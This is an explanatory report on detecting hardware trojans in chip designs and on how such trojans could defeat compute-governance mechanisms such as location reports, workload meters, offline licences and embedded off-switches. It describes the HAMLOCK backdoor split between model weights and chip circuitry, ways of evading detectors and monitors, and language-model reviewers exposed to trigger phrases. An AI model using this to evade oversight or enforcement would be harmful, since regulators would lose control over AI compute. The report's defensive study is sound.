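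$$h_v^{(t+1)} = \text{UPDATE}\left(h_v^{(t)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\left(h_u^{(t)} : u \in N_v\right)\right).$$

A simplified version shows how far the information travels. Each node holds one number, 1 for a counter and 0 for anything else, and each round replaces a node's number with the average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. Node M, which chooses between a data signal and a malicious value, is connected to the data signal and to a trigger T. T is connected to a counter and a constant.

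After one round, T's value is $(0+1+0+0)/4 = 0.25$ and M's is still 0. After the second round, M's value is $(0+0+0.25)/3 \approx 0.08$. It now depends on a counter two steps away, which takes two rounds. Each layer of the network runs one round, so a two-layer network can't connect a trigger to a payload ten gates away.

TROJAN-GUARD produces one classification for a whole design. A detector that classifies individual gates works the same way but skips the merging step and scores each node separately.

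Thorat and colleagues tested the network on 51 designs, 40 with trojans and 11 without. The best version had two layers. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 98.66%, and its recall, the share of infected designs that it flagged, was 92.30%. These results are less impressive given that flagging every design would yield 78% precision and 100% recall. The five-layer version classified 69.4% of designs correctly, compared with 78% for flagging every design.

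The test had only about two clean designs in each round, so it is weak evidence about false alarms. It also included trojans that would soon be found in practice. One counts certain processor instructions, including branches, and stops the processor after about 100 of them, so almost any test program would trigger it.

### Why good and bad results can both be right

Scores in this field range from nearly perfect to little better than chance. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall for individual gates, and a perfect detector scores 1. The first row comes from *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026), and the last from *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (late 2025).

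| Test | What the detector had to go on | Circuits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nader Tehrani and colleagues | The code of all ten possible trojan types | 60 hidden netlists from a contest | Average F1 of 0.957 on infected netlists |
| Xiao and colleagues | Labelled trojans in other circuits | 16 small Trust-Hub netlists | F1 of 0.460 for one standard model |
| *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* | Labelled trojans in Trust-Hub circuits | Netlists of up to 1.78 million nodes | 49–70% accuracy for the best model |

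Nader Tehrani and colleagues used no machine learning in their detector, LoRD. They studied the ten trojan types that Cadence had chosen for a contest at ICCAD 2025, a design-automation conference, and wrote rules to recognise them after synthesis. One of the trojans resets the chip when two particular bytes arrive one after the other. It has to store the previous byte in order to compare it, so LoRD does the following:

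1. It looks for a group of more than six registers that share an input bus and an output bus (a bus is a set of wires that carries one number).
2. It traces the signals forward from the group to a single register, which in this trojan forces the reset.
3. It traces back from that register to the input bus. If the path includes the whole group, it reports every gate it passed.

LoRD classified 19 of the 20 clean netlists (95%) correctly, compared with an average of 70% for the contest's top five teams. Those teams' average F1 on the infected netlists was 0.886. The researchers also trained BERT, a type of language model, on the contest's 30 public netlists, but it flagged far too many gates and had an F1 of 0.254.

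This is strong evidence that synthesis does not hide known trojans very well. We can infer little from it about unknown trojans, since one outside the ten types would match a rule only by chance. The contest had already disclosed which hidden netlists were infected, although the researchers say they set every threshold using the public ones.

Some of the rules might also fail outside the contest. Several work only if the netlist keeps recognisable bus names. Another flags an output bit that depends on more than four differently named buses, because that was rare in the contest's clean designs. But AI chips contain many circuits that multiply many pairs of numbers and add the results, and this pattern could be ordinary arithmetic there.

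Xiao and colleagues tested how well learned detectors work when the surrounding circuit is unfamiliar. Trust-Hub contains several versions of the same host circuit, each with a different trojan. Researchers often pool all the gates and test on a random portion, which leaves almost identical copies of the clean test gates in the training data. Among the hosts with several versions, 46,626 of 46,628 clean gates shared a name with a gate in another version. Xiao and colleagues kept the same models and changed only how they chose the test gates.

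| How they chose the test gates | F1, random forest | F1, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Random gates from all 16 circuits | 0.914 | 0.946 |
| One whole circuit at a time | 0.636 | 0.732 |
| All versions of one host at a time | 0.460 | 0.464 |

Random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, lost half of their apparent skill on hosts that were not in their training data. The drop varied by host. They found at least 92% of the trojan gates in one unfamiliar host and at most 20% in another. The researchers had only five hosts, so they don't claim to know how large the drop would be elsewhere.

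Many published scores may have the same weakness. Thorat and colleagues do not describe keeping versions of the same host together when they split their 51 designs, which included several versions of one encryption engine. Their 98.66% could partly reflect hosts that appeared in both training and testing.

The industrial-scale test changed the host, the trojans and the size at once. The researchers trained three published detectors on Trust-Hub and ran them on seven larger designs. One detector, HW2VEC, ran out of memory on the four largest designs and was no better than chance at finding rare signals in the second- and third-smallest. Netwise and NetVGE processed all seven, but marked only parts of the affected regions and never the exact trigger.

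Size is a separate problem because a trigger and its payload can be many gates apart in a large design. Adding layers would connect them but needs too much memory, and cutting the graph into smaller pieces may separate them.

The test was harsh because the researchers chose locations that were likely to be difficult for detectors. It was also artificial, because they gave the planted circuits harmless payloads so that they could publish them safely. Two of the three detectors came from their own laboratory, so they had no obvious reason to make the detectors look bad.

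The three results are compatible because the detectors had different amounts of help. Like antivirus software, LoRD can recognise a known trojan almost every time and still miss a new one. The learned models were supposed to generalise, but mostly did not. A chip company could reasonably run rules for every published trojan, since LoRD needed less than a minute for all 60 netlists, but it should not take a pass as a sign that no other trojan is present.

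### Twenty gates in a million

Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms, because trojans are so small. Suppose a netlist has a million gates, 20 of them malicious, and a detector flags 95% of malicious gates and 0.1% of clean ones. It would flag 19 malicious gates and about 1,000 clean ones, so the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 20}{0.95 \times 20 + 0.001 \times 999{,}980} \approx \frac{19}{1{,}019} \approx 1.9\%.$$

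For half of its flags to be correct, the detector could flag only one clean gate in about 53,000. Xiao and colleagues tested a random forest on unfamiliar hosts, where it found 39.1% of trojan gates and wrongly flagged 0.31% of clean ones. At those rates, it would produce about 8 correct flags and 3,100 false ones on the same netlist.

A detector can be useful even when few of its flags are correct. At five minutes per flag, an engineer could review all 1,019 flags in about 85 hours, a small amount of work for a chip project. But at the same false-alarm rate, a processor with 100 million gates would produce 100,000 false alarms, and reviewing them would take one person about four years of work.

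Trojan gates are also connected to one another, so software could search for clusters of flagged gates and ignore isolated ones. The benefit would be limited because the legitimate circuits that cause false alarms, such as address decoders, are clusters too. If two detectors made independent mistakes, requiring both to flag a gate would cut false alarms from 1,000 per million gates to one, but detectors that rely on rarity will often wrongly flag the same gates.

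Popryho and colleagues rank the gates instead of setting a fixed threshold, so engineers can inspect as many as they have time for. Their program, ADVERSARIAL, first rewrites the netlist using only two-input AND gates and inversions. It then trains a model on that one circuit to predict which connections exist. Connections that fit the circuit's usual patterns get high scores, and the program ranks gates with unlikely connections first. It needs no labelled trojans, so it avoids the problem of training on Trust-Hub.

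The largest test had 9.87 million nodes, 171 of them malicious. The top 10% of the list contained 90% of the malicious nodes, nine times as many as a random sample of the same size. But that 10% is about 987,000 nodes, of which roughly 154 were malicious, or one in 6,400. Checking them all at one second per node would take an engineer 274 hours.

This measure understates the method's usefulness in one way, because an engineer who recognises one malicious gate can follow its connections to the rest. The first malicious gate's position in the ranking therefore matters most, and in a test circuit of 1,017 nodes it was 34th.

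These results call for caution. The share found in the top 10% was almost exactly 90% on all six of the larger designs, and it is unclear why it would be so uniform when the designs vary 700-fold in size. The Trust-Hub circuits tested also lack the built-in test logic that causes false alarms in real chips. Popryho and colleagues recommend removing test logic before the analysis, but engineers would then need another way to check it, since an attacker could disguise a trojan as test logic.

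### Language models as inspectors

Language models can read Verilog without special training, so researchers have asked them directly whether code contains a trojan. In 2025, a team at the University of Missouri reported up to 97% accuracy for its system, PEARL, according to TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate*. PEARL gives a general model zero, one, or a few examples before the model classifies new code and generates an explanation. The 97% came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, while DeepSeek-V2, an open model, reached about 91%.

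TechRadar says attackers insert trojans during manufacturing, but PEARL could not find those because it reads Verilog. The 97% also depends on the mix of circuits in the test. Suppose one licensed block in 1,000 contained a trojan, and PEARL judged both infected and clean blocks correctly 97% of the time. It would probably flag the infected block, along with about 30 clean ones. The written explanations could make those 30 quicker to dismiss, if they are accurate.

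The tests used Trust-Hub and another old public collection, whose code may well have been in the models' training data. One way to check for memorisation is to alter the code and see whether the scores fall. *TrojanWhisper* (Badawy et al., 2024) reported that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro made no mistakes on the original circuits. On the altered code, Gemini still made none, but GPT-4o found only 85.7% of the trojans. Llama 3.1 found the same share, and a third of its alarms were false.

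These percentages match 6 trojans out of 7, which suggests the test was very small. The models also located triggers much better than payloads. Even on unaltered code, GPT-4o and Gemini identified 82–98% of the trigger's lines but only 32–46% of the payload's. These models are now several generations old, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

A more promising approach is to let a language model run conventional tools. *VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) connects one to a library of 28,221 hardware-security papers and to open-source programs that check, synthesise, simulate and formally verify Verilog. The language model writes the simulation test and interprets each program's output.

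Their demonstration used an S-box, a small part of an AES encryption engine that replaces one byte with another. The hidden trojan waits for a particular three-byte sequence and then leaks the key through a status light. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* describes how a user who knew nothing about it found it in a short conversation:

1. The syntax check passed, so the code was valid.
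2. Synthesis counted several registers that a plain S-box would never need.
3. The simulation supplied the trigger sequence, and the key leaked over eight cycles.
4. A formal tool proved that the design could leak data it should keep private.

Help Net Security points out that the researchers designed and planted the trojan they then found. It was also easy to spot, because a few extra registers stand out in an S-box but would be hard to notice among the thousands in a processor. The demonstration is good evidence that the tools work together, but weak evidence that VeriChat would find a trojan its developers had never seen.

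VeriChat's 87.73% score measures the factual accuracy of its answers to technical questions, not its success at finding trojans. About one claim in eight was wrong, so Saha and colleagues sensibly present it as an aid to existing checks, not a replacement. The tool results are more trustworthy than the answers because an engineer can rerun the simulation and see the key leak without relying on the language model.

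### Measuring a running chip

All the methods above examine design files, so they can't find a trojan that the factory added. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, which Salmani co-wrote, applies the reference-free idea to electromagnetic measurements. The method compares a suspect chip with itself at different moments rather than with a clean chip, which avoids the problem that no two chips are identical.

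1. A probe above the chip records its electromagnetic field during each of 1,000 encryptions, each with a different input.
2. Software turns every recording into a picture that shows which frequencies were strong at each moment.
3. A neural network built for images, followed by a statistical method, reduces each picture to a single number.
4. Software tests whether the 1,000 numbers form one group or more. A clean chip should form one, and a trojan that is active only some of the time should create another.
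5. The chip is suspect if several groups fit the numbers much better than one, and if the software assigns at least 20% of the recordings to the unusual behaviour.

The researchers tried this on an AES engine in an FPGA, with four trojans in turn. Recordings from the clean engine formed one group. Each trojan produced a second group, which held between 21% and 50% of the recordings.

The 21% case is less convincing than it looks. That trojan was active in only 106 of the 1,000 encryptions, but the software put about 211 recordings in the unusual group, so around half of them must have been normal. If the software had sorted every recording correctly, the share would have been 10.6%, and the rule would have classified the chip as free of trojans.

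A bigger limitation is that the researchers knew the triggers and fired them during the measurements. A dormant trojan would produce a single group, as a clean chip does, and 1,000 random inputs have only about a one in 17,000 chance of firing a 24-bit trigger even once. The researchers estimate that even a triggered trojan may be active in only 2–5% of recordings, well below the 20% limit.

The method could still be useful for monitoring a chip in service, where an attacker might one day use the trigger. But ordinary chips do many kinds of work, and each kind could form its own group, so an engine that only encrypts is about the easiest case for the method.

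### Attackers who can test against the detector

Trojans in public benchmarks are fixed, but a real attacker could test a trojan against a published detector and revise it until the detector misses it. ATTRITION, a 2022 project that Xiao and colleagues describe, trained a learning agent to build trojans that evade detectors of this kind. Language models have also written trojans that usually evaded a detector, as described earlier.

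Popryho and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it very hard to make a trojan look like normal logic everywhere, because the trojan must still connect to the rare signals it needs. This is plausible, since a payload must reach something valuable. But they did not test ADVERSARIAL against trojans designed to evade it.

A company can make evasion harder by keeping its detector and thresholds private and by not telling a supplier exactly which gates caused an alarm. It can also add evasive trojans to the training data, although the same approach only partly protected the layout-defect detectors. Combining methods that rely on different evidence should help most. A trojan tuned to look ordinary in a netlist might still leak a key in simulation or break a formal rule about where the key may go.

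An attacker could also poison a learned detector, as researchers did with hotspot detectors. LoRD and COTD avoid this because they use no training data. An engineer can also trace their mistakes to a particular rule.

### When one opaque model judges another

If a language model writes the RTL, another language model is the obvious choice to review it. The review would catch many crude faults with little effort, but the reduction in trojan risk is much harder to estimate.

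If two models each missed 10% of trojans and their mistakes were independent, only 1% of trojans would get past both. If they missed the same trojans because they learned from the same public code, the figure would stay at 10%. The reviewing model should therefore come from a different developer, and it should not see the original request or the comments, which could contain a trigger phrase.

An engineer can simulate an input sequence that a language model flags as leaking a key, but has no such test to run when the model flags nothing. A language model is therefore a reasonable way to find possible trojans but a poor way to establish that a design has none.

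Engineers can estimate how often a reviewer misses trojans by planting known ones, as suggested earlier for other checks. If the reviewer finds all of 100 trojans planted by an unrelated team, the engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3%, because a reviewer that missed 3% would find all 100 less than 5% of the time. This estimate applies only to trojans like the planted ones.

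Unusual designs could also lead a reviewer to miss a trojan. Many of the benchmark circuits date from the 1980s, and the rest are mainly public processors and encryption engines. An optimiser may produce arrangements that resemble none of them, and a detector that looks for rare structure would then raise more false alarms. Engineers who grow used to dismissing those alarms would be more likely to dismiss a real one.

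## Which compute-governance mechanisms depend on the chip being as designed?

Compute governance means regulating AI by controlling or monitoring the chips it runs on. Some methods, such as counting the chips in a building, work even if the chips contain trojans. Others need the chip to report its own activity or to stop working unless it has permission to run, and these rely on circuits that a trojan could change.

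*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for focusing on chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a chip is a physical object, and only a few companies can make the best ones. High-end AI chips for data centres also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them would hardly affect other computing.

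A hardware-enabled mechanism is a chip feature that helps to monitor or enforce compute-governance rules. Most chip security protects the owner from outsiders, but here the owner may want to cheat. O'Gara and colleagues mostly describe attacks by owners who tamper with a chip after delivery. If someone had inserted a trojan during design or manufacture, the owner would not need to open the chip.

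### Location reports

A chip can help to prove where it is by replying quickly to a server in a known place. The server sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server checks the signature and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes $t$ seconds, the chip is at most $ct/2$ away, where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometres, and replies to several servers narrow the area.

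Location verification uses the delay of a chip's reply to estimate where the reply came from, but relies on the signature alone to identify which chip sent it. If a trojan leaked the signing key, the owner could load it into a second device in an approved country and move the real chip elsewhere. Adding more servers would not help, since they would all locate the second device correctly. A second key in each chip would not help either if the same corrupted tool designed the circuits that protect both keys.

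### Signed workload certificates

A chip could also certify how much computing it has done. A meter counts activity, such as clock cycles, and a protected part of the chip signs the total. The signature shows which chip sent the total and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the meter counted correctly.

A trojan that made the meters skip nine of every ten counts would make a training run of $10^{26}$ operations look like one of $10^{25}$. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The run would have appeared exempt from that rule, and the signatures would still have been valid.

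O'Gara and colleagues suggest metering several things at once, such as energy and memory traffic. This would expose a trojan that altered only one meter. But a corrupted tool used to design all the meters could make every count too low by the same proportion.

Certificates also need to cover all the chips in a training run, so another proposal limits how many chips can connect to one another. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could pass data between clusters that are supposed to be separate. A trojan in a small batch of chips might therefore be enough to defeat the limit, and small batches are the hardest to find by taking apart a random sample.

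### Secure boot and offline licences

When a chip with secure boot starts up, it checks the signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and refuses to run anything the manufacturer did not sign. Meters and licence checks often depend on that firmware. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each of its graphics chips, and the security logic on them appears to be formally verified. Formal verification assumes that the silicon matches the design. A trojan would only need to make the signature check return "valid", which might take very few gates. Dorschel and colleagues opened up a processor's protected functions by exchanging three cells.

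Offline licensing goes further than reporting by limiting how much a chip can compute. Each digital licence covers a fixed amount of computing, and when it runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner gets another. Intel already sells a version of this, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock some of a processor's functions. O'Gara and colleagues describe several safeguards for offline licensing, most of them from an earlier proposal by James Petrie, and a trojan could undo each one.

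| Safeguard | Cheating that it prevents | What a trojan could do |
|---|---|---|
| The chip checks the provider's signature | Forging a licence | Accept any signature |
| Each licence has a higher number than the last | Using a licence twice | Reset the stored number |
| Each licence names one chip | Sharing a licence between chips | Give many chips the same identity |
| A meter counts the work done | Working beyond the licence | Slow the count |
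| The chip slows down when the licence expires | Working without a licence | Disconnect the brake |

A trojan could also reject valid licences, which would let somebody disable a rival's chips. Duplicating the licence check would make it harder for an owner to tamper with, but would not help if the same tool put the same fault in both copies.

### Thousands of off-switches

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small, independent security blocks across each AI chip.

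1. Each block generates a random number called a nonce and sends it out of the chip.
2. The authoriser, for example a regulator, signs a licence for that nonce.
3. The block checks the licence against a public key that is wired into the circuit. If it is valid, the block increases its allowance.
4. Every operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops a small but essential piece of logic, such as a switch that routes data.

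The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so restarting the chip gains the owner nothing. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. The paper presents a design but reports no test chip.

An owner trying to unlock a chip physically would have to disable the blocks one at a time without damaging the logic beside them. Even with a 99.9% chance of success on each block, the chance of successfully disabling all 10,000 would be $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about one in 22,000.

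This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. But engineers would normally design one block and copy it, so if a corrupted tool put a trojan in that block, every copy would contain it. Anything that opened one copy would open them all, so 10,000 copies would give no more protection than one.

In Petrie's design, the cryptographic circuit that makes up most of a block has only about 9,000 gates, so people could write and check it without a language model. At one minute per gate, reviewing it would take 150 hours. Equivalence checking could then show whether the synthesis tool had changed it. The design team would also have to check that the chip has no path around the blocks, which Petrie recommends doing by auditing the layout.

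He also suggests using several kinds of block in each chip. The last row of the table follows from the problem of shared tools and is not in his proposal.

| What differs between the blocks | Problem that this limits | Problem that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Physical layout | Weakness in one layout | Trojan in the shared RTL |
| Cryptographic method | A broken signature method | Trojan in the shared allowance counter |
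| Source of the nonce | A faulty random-number generator | Trojan in the shared licence check |
| Design team, language model and tools | Trojan from one of them | Trojan that the factory adds to every kind |

Using several kinds of licence-checking block works well against unauthorised use because any kind that still functions can stop the chip, so an attacker would have to corrupt them all. But variety makes sabotage easier for the same reason. A trojan in just one kind could disable the whole chip by rejecting valid licences, so each additional team or tool is another possible source of sabotage. A buyer worried about a remote shutdown might reasonably prefer fewer kinds of block, while a regulator worried about smuggling might prefer more.

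Many blocks can also help to expose a trojan. Petrie's blocks make each nonce from 128 random bits, so that an old licence never fits a new nonce. If a trojan like the one Becker and colleagues designed left only 32 of those bits random, there would be about 4.3 billion possible nonces. An owner with 10,000 chips, each with 10,000 blocks that renewed their licences twice a day, would collect 200 million licences a day. After 30 days, the owner would have a reusable licence for about three quarters of all possible nonces.

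But the authoriser also sees the nonces. The 200,000 from just 20 chips would have a 99% chance of including a repeat, which would practically never happen with properly random 128-bit numbers. The authoriser could check for repeats for as long as the chips were in use, which would also catch a trojan that activated later.

For trojans in general, Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of the finished chips. The second step could reveal only changes made after the audit.

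### An attack split between a model and its chip

The trojans described so far would defeat a rule about computing. A trojan could also change an AI model's output. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split such an attack between a model's weights and the chip that runs it. They tested it on image classifiers, which score every possible label and choose the highest-scoring one.

1. The attacker adjusts up to three of the model's neurons so that they produce unusually large values when an image contains a certain pattern, in this case a square three pixels wide.
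2. A small circuit on the chip watches those neurons. It doesn't need to read their full 32-bit values, because the sign bit or the eight bits that record the number's rough size are enough.
3. When the values are high, a second circuit raises the score of the label that the attacker has chosen.

The version of the trojan that alters one neuron succeeded on every marked image, across all four image collections and every model tested. The version that alters three neurons succeeded on 93–100% of marked images. Without the trojan, the same models gave the attacker's label to at most 0.6% of marked images. The trojan reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 2.8 percentage points.

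Scanning the model reveals very little. Two programs that look for backdoored models never flagged one, because they search for a pattern that causes a wrong answer, and the model alone gives the right answer (Help Net Security, *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, 2026). After retraining, the one-neuron version of the attack still worked every time, and the three-neuron version worked on at least 89.5% of marked images.

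The evidence that the trojan would go undetected in a chip is much weaker. Amgain and colleagues call it undetectable, but they estimated its size and power use with a synthesis tool, did not make a chip, and tested no method of finding hardware trojans. On the largest accelerator, the trojan took up less than 0.004% of the area. On the smallest, the three-neuron version increased power use by 3.4%, which a comparison with clean chips might reveal. Comparing the netlist with trusted RTL would also expose the extra circuits, however small they were. In the scenario they studied, though, the customer gives the model to an untrusted hardware supplier, and the customer may have no trusted RTL.

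Amgain and colleagues excluded commercial graphics processors and concentrated on specialised chips for devices such as cars and sensors. A general-purpose chip can run a given neuron on any of many identical circuits. They say that a vendor who controls the software could steer the altered neurons to the circuits with the trojan, but they did not test this. A developer that controls its own weights and how they run on the chips would probably be a much harder target.

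HAMLOCK matters for proposals to certify which model a chip is running. A certificate could correctly identify weights that had passed every safety test even though the chip changed the model's answers. Testing the model on the chips that will run it would reveal this only if the tests happened to include the pattern that triggers the attack.

### The trust problem between states

If two governments agree to limit AI, the country using a chip may fear that the country that designed it can spy on its work or switch it off. The country checking compliance may fear that the user has a hidden way around the limit. If the user designs its own chips, the country checking compliance has to trust a foreign design.

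A documented off-switch would not reassure the user, because it gives a foreign authority the power the user fears. Petrie says that security blocks must not let anyone block legitimate use, extract data or alter calculations. He adds that outsiders could trust them only after a detailed investigation of their design, manufacturing and key handling. Each chip would also send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which might worry the operators of a data centre deliberately cut off from the internet.

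This distrust has a precedent. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip for telephones and other communications, with built-in access for government agencies that could show legal authority. O'Gara and colleagues note that concerns about privacy and about weaknesses in the chip kept it from being widely adopted.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with American export rules. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It also cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips.

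Bill Foster, a congressman who supported such a requirement, had said that many existing chips, including Nvidia's, already contained the technology, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*. A social media account with reported links to Chinese state television claimed that hardware backdoors in the H20 could allow remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor, according to the same site's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*.

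The regulator's statement, as TRT World quotes it, identifies no suspicious circuit and describes no test. It is evidence that China distrusts the chip, but not that the chip contains a trojan. Nvidia's denial can't settle whether it does. Even if a Chinese laboratory had Nvidia's layout and compared it with photographs of an H20, it could only show that the factory had followed the layout, which could itself contain a trojan.

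### The Chip Security Act

The lawmakers' proposal became the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced American chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

Descriptions of the Chip Security Act differ on whether it requires tracking. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* summarises a congressional committee's press release, which says the Commerce Department would have to introduce location verification. ZDNet Korea says the bill does not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown.

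The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act defines a "chip security mechanism" to cover software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman reads these as alternatives from which the Commerce Department could choose. The department would have a year after the bill became law to require a mechanism that shows, as far as practicable, whether an exported chip has been illegally diverted. According to ZDNet Korea, the department could also waive some rules that would harm American competitiveness.

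How much a trojan would matter depends on the mechanism. If a chip has to answer location messages, a trojan could leak its key. An inspector who checks that the right number of genuine chips are in the right building does not depend on their circuits in this way. Rehman objects that the "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them, but this objection is unrelated to chip design.

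The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

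According to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to include the bill in the annual defence package. The bill had not yet become law, but its chances looked good because Congress has passed the defence package every year for half a century.

### Cheaper ways to cheat

Many attacks on AI hardware work even when the chip is exactly as designed. The attacker may exploit a software bug, a bad setting or physical access to the machine. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker with access to a processor that helps run a data centre could change a model's weights in memory in less than a minute if certain protections were off, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

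Weaknesses in server management are common. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets staff control the machine remotely. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that HD Moore presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in these controllers and related products from eight vendors at the DEF CON 34 security conference. Given his findings, roughly one in three controllers on companies' internal networks was easy to break into. Some of the affected machines held a million dollars' worth of graphics processors.

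An owner with time and equipment may be able to break the security of even dedicated security chips. One expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that researchers had broken every such module they had obtained. The experts still wanted these modules on AI chips, because a part that handles only security is simpler to protect. When the same chips both run AI and check it, improving their security can delay the whole product, which is one reason to add checks outside the chip.

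A trojan would be a comparatively poor choice for most attackers. They would have to insert it before or during manufacture, long before anyone knows exactly how the chip will be used. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years and that a new generation appears about every two, so the attacker would have to keep repeating the work. Amgain and colleagues cite documented backdoors in military-grade FPGAs as evidence that their attack is practical. If they mean the ProASIC3, this is weak evidence, because its hidden function was probably a factory test interface. They acknowledge that nobody has observed widespread attacks of this kind on AI accelerators.

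A trojan becomes more attractive if the attacker already controls the design company, a widely used tool or the factory, and needs the cheating to stay secret for years. A government that wanted to evade a treaty on AI might be in that position. One that didn't mind being caught could remove its chips from monitoring. At present, securing management controllers and firmware would probably prevent far more cheating than searching for trojans. Trojans could become a bigger concern if the easier attacks stopped working. Because chips take years to design, a verifier who waited until then to guard against trojans would have to rely on chips already in use.

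## How could a verifier cope with chips whose design it does not trust?

A verifier checks whether another party, the prover, is keeping to an agreement on AI. If the verifier doesn't trust the designer of the prover's chips, it can ask for the design and check it, but checking a whole AI chip is still an open research problem. The verifier could instead rely on something smaller and simpler than the chip, or on measurements from outside it.

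### Four steps

Checking the design takes four steps, according to an appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker, of the American research organisation RAND, and colleagues.

1. The designer discloses the design, either publicly or only to the verifier.
2. The verifier confirms that this is the real design, by taking apart and photographing a random sample of chips or by supervising their manufacture.
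3. The verifier tests the design for flaws, using mathematical proof, expert attackers and ordinary test cases.
4. The verifier deals with what it finds. It can patch software, but it usually can't repair finished silicon. It may have to refuse the chip, cancel the cryptographic keys that a flaw exposes, or use a method of verification that doesn't depend on the chip.

Designers will resist the first step because rivals could copy the design. Baker and colleagues think the loss may be smaller than it seems, since thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading AI chip designs. Software that lets the verifier test a design without seeing it would help, but only if it runs on a computer the verifier already has reason to trust.

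The second step is slow, but several laboratories or machines could share the work. For a chip with 100 layers, a laboratory could strip each of 100 copies down to a different layer. At the $30,000 per chip that the researchers assume for Nvidia's H100, this would destroy about $3 million of chips. That is affordable if every chip contains the trojan. If only 1% do, the laboratory would need the 299 copies calculated earlier for each layer, and would destroy almost $900 million of chips.

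Research on hardware security often assumes that the designer is honest and the factory is not. If the designer is also untrusted, the verifier has to check both that the chip matches the design and that the design contains no trojans. The verifier also has to take away the designer's usual power to sign new firmware, because new firmware could undo an inspection.

The designer might also understate the chip's speed. If a chip ran 50% faster than stated, a verifier who multiplied hours of use by the speed on the data sheet would count a training run of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations as $10^{26}$. The verifier could expose this by comparing the chip with familiar ones, or by working out its speed from the scanned circuit and its measured clock rate.

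### From the layout back to the intent

A verifier that has confirmed that the chips match a disclosed layout still has to find out whether the layout matches the disclosed RTL. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

The first method is circuit extraction, in which software identifies the components and wires in the layout and rebuilds the netlist. The verifier can then compare the netlist with the RTL by equivalence checking. Chip companies already use such methods to investigate failures and patent disputes. If the designer has handed over the layout file, the software can work from that instead of images, which avoids errors in reading them. The verifier must also rule out analogue additions, such as a trigger that stores charge, because a list of gates may not describe them.

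The second is for the verifier to run the disclosed RTL through the same synthesis and layout tools again and compare the new layout with the disclosed one. An exact match would rule out changes made to the files after the tools produced them, including analogue additions. But it would not rule out a corrupted tool, which would add the same trojan again. Circuit extraction followed by equivalence checking is therefore the stronger test against a corrupted tool.

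Baker and colleagues warn that the design tools may not produce the same layout twice, because they give up repeatability to run faster. If the layouts differ, the verifier has to compare what the circuits do, and it could have done that with the original layout alone.

Running the tools again also takes a lot of computing power. The researchers cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that modern design software uses 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores on a single design. A complete run that took two weeks on 50,000 cores would use 16.8 million core-hours and cost about $670,000 at four cents per core-hour. A government could easily pay that, but it might find it harder to get licences for the tools and the factory's confidential data about its manufacturing process, which the layout tools need.

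### What learned tools add

Baker and colleagues do not discuss machine-learning design tools. These tools make little difference to circuit extraction unless a model wrote the RTL, because the RTL is then no longer independent evidence of what people intended.

A verifier can often rerun the design tools without rerunning the model, even if the model made thousands of choices. If a model searched for good tool settings, the designer can record the winning settings, and the verifier needs to run the ordinary tools only once with them. If a model placed the memory blocks, the designer can record their positions. If a model wrote RTL, the designer can hand over the RTL. With these records, the verifier can confirm that the layout follows from the model's choices, but not that the choices were harmless.

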